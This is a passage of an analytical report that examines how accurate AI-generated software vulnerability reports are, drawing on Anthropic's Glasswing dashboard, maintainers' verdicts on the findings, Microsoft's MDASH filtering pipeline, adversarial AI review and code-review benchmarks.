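| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without review | 175 | 1,129 | 3,225 |
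| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

For the reported and patched flaws in the first column, Anthropic used a firm's or maintainer's severity rating where one existed, and the model's own rating otherwise.

In the 164 days between the two dates, the firms reviewed 4,476 more findings and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%, so the precision of what they checked went up. But the models produced about 91 new candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic stopped scanning.

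### What Anthropic counts as a success

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude has produced, before any triage. The 37,966 candidates are therefore guesses of varying quality, though press reports often describe them as vulnerabilities Anthropic has found.

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if one of the firms has confirmed it as real, even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic says it uses this definition because it hears from the firms before it hears from the maintainers. It also warns that the firms can be wrong, and calls the number of true positives just one proxy for impact.

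Of the 1,752 findings in the May set, all of which the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. The other 493 real findings were less serious than the model had rated them. A maintainer who has time only for serious flaws would care about the 62.4%.

### The candidates nobody has checked

Both percentages describe only the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, and concluded that it was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate holds only if the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the reviewed ones.

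Help Net Security reports Echo's warning that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. The May figures support this. Candidates rated high or critical made up 27% of the total but roughly nine in ten of those reviewed, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first.

The direction of this bias is less clear. A severe finding may be easier to confirm, since it often comes with a crash that a firm can reproduce. But a model that overstates severity will also put some of its worst mistakes in the top category. Subtracting the first column of the table from the second leaves about 148 reviewed findings with lower ratings, of which about 139 (94%) were real, a slightly higher share than for the severe ones. But the sample is small, and someone also chose which of these findings to review. The subtraction is also approximate, because Anthropic assessed a few of the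 1,752 itself.

The reviewed findings put only loose limits on the whole. If u is the precision among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates in November, then

overall precision = (6,009 + 31,590 × u) / 37,966

If u is 94.2%, the total is also 94.2%. If u is 50%, the total is 57%, and if u is 10%, the total is 24%. Without any assumption about u, the total could be anywhere between 16% and 99%.

The firms could estimate u to within about five percentage points by checking 400 candidates drawn at random from the unreviewed pile. That would add only 6% to the reviews they had done by November. Anthropic has published no such sample. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, raised the problem when Anthropic had released only 198 reviewed severity ratings. It pointed out that outsiders did not know the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered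 output, and that similar models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that somebody has already fixed.

The unreviewed findings matter because they are most of what maintainers receive. By May, 71% of the reports Anthropic had sent had no outside review, and by November the share was 63%. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. By Anthropic's own counts, that was true of little more than a third of the reports, and the 94.2% figure does not apply to the rest.

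### Verdicts from people who own the code

Maintainers can judge things that an outside firm may miss, such as whether a behaviour is deliberate. Stenberg, who maintains curl, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received access. Someone else scanned curl with it and sent him the report, which covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) was amused by the word "confirmed", since the only confirmation had come from the model.

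After several hours of work, the curl team confirmed one of the five as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already explains.

That is a precision of 20% for vulnerabilities, or 40% if the ordinary bug counts. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any mistakes among them. If all of those were right, about 22 of the 25 findings, or 88%, were real flaws. The model was good at finding faulty code but much worse at judging whether a fault was a vulnerability.

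Curl was a hard test because its team had already used several other AI tools, which had led to between two and three hundred fixes in under a year. Few easy flaws remained, which would have lowered any scanner's precision. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools and concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. But one scan by an unnamed operator can't establish that, because the earlier tools had searched the code first.

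Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had a better experience. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and that its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare was searching its own code and knew what its systems were meant to do, so it could sort the results quickly. Anthropic, which makes the model, published the comparison without giving a false positive rate for either the model or the humans. Mozilla's result is easier to assess because it fixed the 271 vulnerabilities it found in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in version 148.

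### Withdrawn, duplicate or false

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. For each one, it first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. This proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the finding is correct.

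Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has reviewed the ledger several times. In September he counted 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% were true positives, because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. He also cited the curl scan as support.

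The withdrawals are weak evidence for this. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if it repeats a known issue, or if an edit to the details produced a new hash and therefore a new entry. Even if all 245 had been false, they would make up 9% of the ledger, about what one would expect with a precision of 91%. Comparing them with the fixes doesn't help either, because withdrawing a finding takes a moment and fixing one often takes months. The outside firms whose verdicts the 91.4% summarises never reviewed the curl scan.

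Duplicates were a bigger problem. By November the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, of which Garrity counted 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A duplicate here is an entry for a bug that Anthropic's own models had also reported under another entry. More than a fifth of the entries were therefore repeats, even though Anthropic had defined its candidates as distinct.

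Anthropic had already sent many of these repeats to maintainers. In October it said it had passed on nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that wanted them, but the November dashboard shows only 3,225. Anthropic explains that many reported findings repeated others, and that it stopped counting them, along with some it withdrew. The totals for all reports, acknowledged reports and reports sent directly fell, but the total for reports sent through the firms did not. This suggests that the firms had caught most repeats before sending, while projects that took unreviewed reports had to spot the repeats themselves.

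Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the firms. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to limited capacity, yet Garrity found only 193 entries in the ledger still waiting to be sent. The ledger may lag behind the reviews, but some of the other 4,147 findings are probably duplicates or flaws that nobody would fix. These count as true positives, although there is little point in reporting them.

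### How serious the flaws were

Some of the top ratings were deserved. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, Mythos found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake website as a real bank's. Mythos also built a working attack that used the flaw.

Overall, though, maintainers rated the flaws much less severe than Claude did. Garrity calculated that, among the ledger findings both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Echo had found the same pattern in May in 27 published flaws. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It had rated eight of the 27 critical, and only one kept that rating.

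In two of Echo's examples, a flaw's severity depended on information that Claude could not get from the code. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running business processes, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would need to already control an area of the system that held a privileged internal credential. A "critical" flaw in the storage software MinIO required the attacker to already have the system's master token, and even then allowed only reading. An outside firm rated this flaw high, and MinIO settled on medium.

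The firms' ratings were closer to Claude's. On the November dashboard, the two ratings matched exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases. Most of the matches were findings that both rated high. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%. When the firms disagreed with Claude, they chose a lower rating about three times as often as a higher one.

The 1,868 cases are also a selected sample, because they include only findings in the ledger and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws. Findings that a firm has downgraded are therefore less likely to be included, which makes the agreement look better. In the May set, the firms agreed with the model's rating of high or critical for 69% of the confirmed findings. Among the ledger cases that Claude rated high or critical, the share is 96%. Better ratings from newer models may explain some of that increase, but selection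 probably explains a good part of it.

Anthropic argues that maintainers apply rules specific to their project, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. The Temporal and MinIO cases support that, but it doesn't make the ratings more useful to the people who receive them. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained that Anthropic didn't publish the individual scores behind each rating, so nobody could see where a rating had gone wrong. Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a high rating commits them to urgent work. Anthropic says it generally defers to maintainers when they disagree with a rating.

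### What a count of patches can prove

As of May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a copy of the dashboard's text from May posted to a security mailing list, shows that 88 of the 97 had a public record. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that almost nothing had been fixed. He thought something was fishy about the data and objected that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without the details.

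Anthropic's explanation was that many reports were still within their 90 days, that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The 90-day period now explains much less. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for the reports sent by May, about three in five of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them may have been duplicates, but overload now looks like the better explanation.

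Other figures from the May update also point to a shortage of labour. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's paid scanning product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable model, but they had paid staff fixing their own code. Open-source maintainers also seem to have fixed the serious flaws first, as they had patched 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical and 2% of the others.

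A missing patch is poor evidence that a finding was false. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, which is consistent with a precision of 94% or a much lower one. A patch is better evidence that a finding was real, because a maintainer has looked at the code and decided to change it. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than its true positive rate. But maintainers also patch ordinary bugs, as curl did after the Mythos scan, so a patch does not prove that an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

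A patch also doesn't prove that Anthropic's report prompted it. Garrity found 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic says it counts only patches that arrive after its report, but someone else may have reported the same flaw in the meantime. The patch count is best read as a rough minimum for the number of real problems among the reports. It is weaker evidence of how many would have gone unnoticed without Anthropic.

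The number of fixed findings is in dispute. In September, Garrity found only 202 in the ledger, when the dashboard showed 421. In November, he found 217, when the dashboard showed 629. He took the mismatch as a sign of careless bookkeeping, but his figures may cover only the patches that Anthropic has already made public. He could name the projects behind the 202 fixes, and project names appear in the ledger only after the disclosure period has ended.

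### Sending findings without review

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects and emails the results to their maintainers without human review. Each report explains the flaw, shows how to reproduce it and, where possible, suggests a fix. Anthropic warned that some reports could be "incorrect or invalid" (Engadget, *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*). The company presented the service as a way around the bottleneck of human review. By then, people had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

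To test an early version, Anthropic had security testers assess 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. One false alarm in 97 is a low rate, but with so few findings the true rate could be as high as 5 or 6%. The test again left out findings with lower severity ratings.

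Maintainers' own results partly fill that gap. According to iXBT's *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), WolfSSL received 74 reports and judged two of them false, and five became CVE entries. Curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November, with 23 ordinary bugs listed separately. The scanner had rated one of the 45 medium and 44 low. Only four of the 45 proved to be neither vulnerabilities nor ordinary bugs.

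| Findings | Judged by | Real in any sense | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 rated high or critical, May | Mostly outside firms | 91% | 62% (high or critical) |
| 5 from the Mythos scan of curl | Curl | 40% | 20% (vulnerability) |
| 97 from the OSS Scanner test | Security testers | 99% | 88% (met disclosure criteria) |
| 74 reports to wolfSSL | WolfSSL | 97% | 7% (CVE entry) |
| 45 reports to curl | Curl | 91% | 11% (vulnerability) |

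Apart from the five findings in the Mythos scan, at least nine in ten findings in each group were real in some sense. Under stricter tests, the share that passed ranges from 7% to 88%. This is partly because the tests differ. A CVE entry is harder to get than a tester's approval, and curl had recently tightened its criteria. Severity also affects the results, because the scanner's low-rated findings are mostly plain bugs that it has labelled as vulnerabilities. In curl's early results, 19 of the first 34 findings were not vulnerabilities, but most of the findings that curl turned down still described something wrong in the code. Infosecurity Magazine treats these early results as a sign of trouble with AI reports, though the trouble they show is mostly mislabelling.

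An average also doesn't show how valuable a single find can be. iXBT quotes Stenberg as saying that the scanner helped uncover one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years. Finding a flaw like that can justify many hours spent on trivial ones.

### Who pays for the checking

When a report goes through the firms, Anthropic arranges the first check and the maintainers see only the reports that pass. With OSS Scanner, the maintainers do all the checking. At half an hour per report, the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent directly by November would take about 1,600 hours to check, spread over hundreds of projects. The duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting would add several hundred hours.

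Anthropic provides funding mostly as computing credits. SecurityWeek reports that the company's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. The credits pay for running a model, which may take over some of the sorting, but they don't pay for volunteers' time. The scanner's terms also limit Anthropic's liability to $1,000 and warn that a suggested patch may break the code.

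One argument for the arrangement is that the maintainers, who do the checking, have agreed to it. They choose whether to receive the reports, and they can pause them or leave. Anthropic says the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time left over. It sets no publication deadline for unreviewed findings, so a project can let them wait.

A project's choice to turn the scanner off is limited, because other people can still find the flaws. Curl had closed its inbox in July because of overload, but still enrolled in late October. Stenberg reasoned that if curl had not asked for the 45 findings, other people would probably have found them and reported them separately. One email that lists each finding separately is easier to handle than reports of the same flaws from a dozen strangers. The curl team had apparently assessed 34 of the 45 findings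 by the next day, a far faster rate than when a single report took 1.5 to 12 hours.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that an engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a real exploit. He considered Anthropic's reports, including the raw output, as good as those from people and sometimes better.

Others prefer to have someone sort the model's findings before a maintainer sees them. When Nesbitt (2026) ran a couple of AI scanners on curl in May, most of the output didn't count as a security problem under the project's own rules. He built a tool called Scrutineer that security engineers use for this sorting.

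The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, did some of the work before the scan. In August it scanned 230 repositories in three days with Mythos 5, a later version of the model. By then, 75 project committees had written threat models, and the foundation's security team had checked each one. A threat model states what a project trusts, what it leaves to the people who run the software and what it doesn't try to defend against. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less and that few findings were false, though it gives no figure for false findings and thanks Anthropic for donating the capacity. OSS Scanner accepts similar guidance on which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. A project that writes this guidance can expect fewer useless findings, but its maintainers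 have to find the time.

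## Checking findings before they are sent: Microsoft's MDASH and adversarial review

The firms that check findings for Anthropic fell further behind every day, because each check took a person's time. Several companies and researchers now have AI systems do most of the checking before a person reads a finding. These filters are cheap to run and can remove most false alarms. But they also discard some real flaws, and a whole panel of AI reviewers can confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

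### How a filtering pipeline works

Microsoft's system has the codename MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. It runs more than 100 agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions and tools. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. Prepare: the system indexes the code and works out where an attacker's input could enter.
2. Scan: agents that specialise in particular kinds of flaw read the code and write up candidates with their evidence.
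3. Validate: other agents argue for and against each candidate, mainly over whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and exploit it.
4. Dedupe: the system merges candidates that describe the same flaw, for instance because one patch would fix them both.
5. Prove: where the type of flaw allows it, an agent writes an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs the program on it.

Validation catches faulty reasoning. For example, a scanning agent might report that a negative length would crash a function, and a validating agent might then find an earlier line that rejects negative lengths. Merging duplicate findings saves the reader from checking the same flaw twice, though it doesn't affect whether the findings are correct. The last stage runs the program to catch reported flaws that still seem plausible after validation but don't actually occur. It comes last because building and running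 a large program takes far longer than reading an argument about it.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a similar design, in which validating agents are told to disprove each finding. Cloudflare recommends using different models for discovery and validation, because a single model tends to read the same code the same way each time.

### What Microsoft has measured

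When Microsoft announced MDASH in May 2026, it reported a test on StorageDrive, a sample device driver it uses in job interviews for security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws. Microsoft has never published the code, so models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms.

That is perfect precision and recall, but from one run on one small target. A system that is wrong in one finding out of eight would get 21 right in a row about 6% of the time. An interview exercise with 21 planted flaws also has a much higher base rate of flaws than ordinary code, which makes high precision easier to reach.

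Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components that still contained since-patched flaws, which its security response team had confirmed over five years. MDASH found 96% of the 28 known flaws in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all seven in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. Seven is a very small sample, and a system with a true recall of 65% would find all seven about one time in twenty.

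These results may also overstate the system's performance. Microsoft designed its agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, and if those vulnerabilities included the test cases, recall on unfamiliar flaws would be lower. Microsoft also attributes part of the clfs.sys result to an add-on it wrote for that component. The add-on can build log files that trigger a suspected flaw, and MDASH would not have that help on a component without its own add-on.

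Even perfect recall on known flaws wouldn't establish MDASH's precision, because false alarms don't affect recall. A scanner that flagged every function in tcpip.sys would also find all seven flaws. To measure precision, somebody would have to check everything else that MDASH reported. Microsoft cautions that the figures describe past cases and don't predict how many future flaws the system will find.

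Microsoft's best evidence from current code is 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, that its engineers found with MDASH and then patched. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft published neither a false positive rate nor the number of candidates from which the 16 came. The share of candidates that were real would be 80% if there were 20 of them, but only 0.8% if there were 2,000.

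### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company Microsoft reported on a pilot of MDASH with six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub blog). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is fewer than one report for every twenty findings.

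The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 describes the order of the checks in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), but not how many findings each one removed. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand whether each remaining problem was real, and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The findings removed as duplicates may have been correct, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that 95% of the raw findings were false.

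By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and shipped 14 of those fixes in a release. The other 44 reports may be wrong, unimportant or still pending, so if every fixed flaw was real, the precision of the reports is between 56% and 100%. By the same month, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported under Project Glasswing. The pilot's higher share may be due as much to the ready-made fixes as to better filtering, and all six projects had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

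Maintainers seem to have valued the fixes most. A Netty maintainer said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report, and that reports with a checked suggestion made the work much faster.

This filter relied heavily on people. 商傳媒 reports that manual checking took about two days per project. Assuming eight-hour days, that is roughly one hour per report sent if one researcher did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked throughout. They probably spent some of that time on findings they rejected. If maintainers had received 2,000 raw findings, reading them at ImageMagick's pace would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with between 100 and 670 hours for the researchers.

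### Reviewers with orders to refute

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a much fuller account of what a filter rejects. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Several agents searched different parts of each target, and every candidate security flaw then had to pass four stages.

| Stage | Test | Result |
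|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is exploitable, two try to refute it | about 63% rejected |
| B | Two argue for it, three against, one of them a stronger model | about 42% of the survivors rejected |
| C | Agents run code to confirm the flaw and reassess its severity | severity lowered in 8 of 9 cases |
| D | A model from another developer criticises a short summary | about 5 candidates rejected |

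In the first two stages, a candidate finding needs a plausible attack and fails if any opposing agent finds a refutation based on the code. Some opposing agents see only the claim, without the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive write-up can't influence them. Others see everything, because a refutation sometimes depends on the details.

The process rejected about 135 of some 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal developed the four stages during the campaign and assigned the rejections to them afterwards, and no second person checked the assignments. The stage figures don't quite match the total, because stages A and B account for about 134 rejections and Agarwal credits stage D with about five more. The cleanest result comes from two software libraries, lcms2 and wolfSSL, where the finished procedure rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%.

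A rejection rate doesn't show that the filter is accurate, since discarding 79% of candidates at random would produce the same rate. The better test is what happened to the roughly 36 candidates that passed. Agarwal lists four security flaws with CVE numbers and eight other security-related fixes that maintainers merged, together about a third of those that passed. Other reports were still under review, so the final share may be higher. Agarwal's total of more than 36 successful outcomes is a different count, which includes over 20 defects in technical specifications.

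Most of those specification defects were minor. In the C++ standard, the process confirmed about 20 of 23 candidates, but 19 of those concerned wording and only one affected what the standard requires. Agarwal also tried the process on Chrome's JavaScript engine and on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and it confirmed none of the candidates. Agarwal never ran the process with one stage removed, so the results don't show which stages are necessary.

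### An OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Agarwal made running the code compulsory after a failure in an early search of OpenSSL, the encryption library. The search used more than 80 agents, which reported a "padding oracle" in the part of the library that handles encrypted messages. A padding oracle is a program that reacts differently depending on whether the filler bytes in a message are correct. An attacker who can tell the two reactions apart can send many altered copies of a message and gradually work out its contents.

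Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it, including a stronger model acting as arbiter. Agarwal says elsewhere that more than 80 agents endorsed the claim, a figure that seems to include every agent in the campaign.

Then a new agent that had not seen the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values in the two cases that mattered, so an attacker could not have used those values to tell the cases apart.

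The agents had all assumed that correct padding meant the program had recovered the real key to the message. That is true of the original message, but when one of the attacker's altered copies has correct padding, the program gets a wrong key and fails a later integrity check, just as it does when the padding is bad. Adding more reviewers didn't help because they all made the same mistake.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

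Microsoft says that a finding becomes more credible when the opposing agent can't refute it. How much more credible depends on how often that agent also fails to refute false findings. Agarwal cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which language models acting as judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. The noisy reviewer in the earlier worked example produced 80 true findings and 495 false ones, a precision of 13.9%. Keeping only the findings that one such judge accepted would raise precision to 17% at most.

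Now suppose a better checker approves all 80 true findings and only 20% of the false ones. If several such checkers make their mistakes independently, each one removes four-fifths of the remaining false findings. But suppose half of each checker's mistakes are common to all of them. Then every checker approves the same 10% of the false findings, because those rest on an assumption the checkers share. Each checker also approves about 11% of the other false findings, independently of the other checkers, so it still approves 20% of the false findings overall.

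| Checkers who must all approve | False findings left, independent errors | Precision | False findings left, half of errors shared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 45% | 99 | 45% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 55 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 50 | 61% |
| 10 | almost none | about 100% | 50 | 62% |

If s is the share of false findings that fool every checker and e is the error rate on the others, the share that survives n checkers is

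s + (1 − s) × eⁿ

As n grows, the second term soon becomes negligible, leaving s. In the example, going from three checkers to ten raises precision only from 61.5% to 61.8%. When errors overlap this much, ten approvals are only slightly stronger evidence for a finding than three, even though they look like overwhelming support.

The 50% overlap is an assumption, but there is evidence that language models share mistakes. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time, and that more capable models' errors overlap more. This is why stage D uses a model from a different developer. In the search of the libfuse library, that model found mistakes in three of 19 proposed fixes that the other agents had approved, and three bugs they had missed. Using a different developer's model doesn't remove the overlap entirely, because models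 from different developers are still trained on much of the same text.

Adding checkers that can each veto a finding also raises the chance of rejecting a real flaw. If ten checkers each wrongly reject 5% of real flaws, independently of one another, together they reject about 40%.

Running the program is a better check because its result doesn't depend on the models' analysis of the code. It can still mislead if the test is badly designed. In Agarwal's search of wolfSSL, a test seemed to confirm that the library leaked secret information, but the test was detecting a value it had computed itself.

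### Filtering the warnings of conventional analysers

A conventional code analyser applies fixed rules to code without running it. It often warns about a sequence of steps the program can never take, because it doesn't detect that the conditions along the way contradict each other. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out the 328 false alarms among 433 warnings about Tencent's advertising software. The warnings covered three common types of bug, and two rounds of human review had settled which were real.

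The best methods combined conventional analysis with a language model. In one, conventional analysis extracts the conditions required for the program to reach the reported bug, and a language model judges whether they can all be true at once. Depending on the model, this removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, leaving about 7 to 20. If the filter kept every real bug, precision would rise from 24% to 84–94%.

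The filter would not have kept every real bug. Du and colleagues describe its recall as high, and with 105 real bugs, each percentage point of recall is about one bug. At 95% recall, for example, the filter would wrongly discard about five. At 10 to 20 minutes per false alarm, removing the false alarms saves developers roughly 50 to 107 hours, or between 10 and 21 hours for each bug lost in that example. That may be acceptable when the lost bug is a divide-by-zero error in an advertising system, but probably not when it is a flaw that lets strangers take over a computer.

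The test may also have been easier than daily use. Du and colleagues left out warnings with incomplete code or missing context, which give a filter the least information. Most of the methods they compared did worst on null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use data that isn't there, and these made up about half of all warnings in Tencent's records. The filters also did poorly on very long code and complicated chains of conditions.

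These results don't directly apply to findings written by AI. As Agarwal points out, a conventional analyser's warning comes from a fixed rule, so a language model that checks it is unlikely to repeat the analyser's mistake. When language models both write and check a finding, the same gap in their training can cause errors at both steps.

### Applying the project's own rules

Running the code shows what a program does but not whether its developers consider that a vulnerability. In the scan of curl with Mythos, three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities were limitations that curl's documentation already described. A test could have reproduced that behaviour without revealing that the reports were wrong.

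Scrutineer, the sorting tool that Nesbitt built after his own scans of curl, deals with this kind of error. He made it for Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software. It checks findings against a project's stated rules about what counts as a vulnerability before a maintainer sees them. A finding that fails this check may still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing.

Such a filter can only apply rules that somebody has written down. Agarwal's agents once confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in the list of changes between two versions of a proposal. The process caught that mistake, but many smaller projects keep no record of such decisions.

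### What filtering costs

Computing is the smallest cost in the cases with published figures. Agarwal spent about $250 on a subscription for the whole campaign, or roughly $62 per CVE, but that excludes a month of spare-time work by someone with security expertise. The filters at Tencent took between 2 and 110 seconds per warning. At the slowest rate, all 433 warnings would have taken about 13 hours of machine time.

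Microsoft has not published the cost of an MDASH scan. It says a newer setup costs half as much as its previous best one, with a small specialised model handling up to 90% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 handling the rest. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave no figures for usage or computing time, so outsiders can't check the claim.

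Filtering also delays reports. A real flaw remains open to attack while it waits for validation or for a free researcher, and someone else with a similar tool may find it. A team can shorten the delay for the most dangerous candidates by checking them first, but the others then wait longer.

The most serious cost is real flaws that the filter throws away. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* gives an unusually clear breakdown of these for CyberGym, a test of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. MDASH receives a description of each flaw along with the code and has to make the program crash. It failed on 52 cases:

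| Stage | Failures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | Did not find the intended flaw |
| Validate | 10 | Found it, but rejected it as a false alarm |
| Prove | 34 | Could not produce a working demonstration |

MDASH therefore found the flaw in 44 of the 52 failures and lost it during checking. Those 44 are only about 3% of the test, but real searches don't start with a description of the flaw. Every case in CyberGym contains a real flaw, so the test can't measure how many false alarms the checks would have removed.

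Many of the failures in the last stage had little to do with how serious the flaw was. Some programs accept only complicated files such as fonts or PDFs, and the agents couldn't construct a valid file that also reached the faulty code. Other programs took too long to build, or crashed on the agents' machine but not on the one that scored the test. Microsoft says this stage is the main bottleneck in real use as well. A rule that discards every finding without a demonstration would therefore favour flaws in programs that are easy to build and accept simple input. One of the four critical Windows flaws that MDASH found can be exploited only for a very short time while several parts of the system run at once, and such flaws are especially hard to trigger on demand.

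Validation can also fail because of how a finding is written. In one case, the scanning agent correctly found that the program could use memory after releasing it. But it described only a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory, and the validating agent rejected the finding because it found no way for that to happen. When Microsoft tried newer models, one identified the exact line that released the memory, which gave the validating agent something definite to check. With newer models, MDASH solved 19 to 23 of the 52 failed cases, depending on which model wrote the demonstrations.

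Agarwal almost lost one of the four CVEs in this way. Every reviewer rejected a flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Agarwal overruled them after another agent, told to look for smaller triggers, found a 4.8-kilobyte one. Agarwal suggests automating this step by having a separate agent argue for any candidate that all the reviewers reject, but has not yet tested the idea.

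## AI reviewers of code changes: what benchmarks and field data show

Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the main code. At this stage, a code-review bot receives the diff (the lines added and removed) and sometimes other project files. It uses a language model to look for problems and posts its findings as comments on the pull request. The author then fixes each problem, explains why it isn't one, or ignores the comment.

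A review bot can run on every change, so even one false comment per pull request soon adds up, and its comments normally go straight to the author unchecked. Besides reporting bugs, it may suggest a clearer name, another test or a simpler method, and good programmers can disagree about any of these. It is therefore often unclear whether a comment is right, and benchmarks that use different methods to judge correctness give very different figures.

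### Matching what human reviewers asked for

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In 500, human reviewers had asked for at least one change beyond formatting or documentation. In the other 500 they had asked for none, and the researchers tried to exclude any with bugs that were fixed later. A language model extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and graduate students checked the results.

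Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each review tool by comparing the tool's comments with the list of requested changes. A comment that matches an item on the list counts as correct, and any other comment counts as a false positive. Human experts who did the same matching on 100 reviews mostly agreed with the model.

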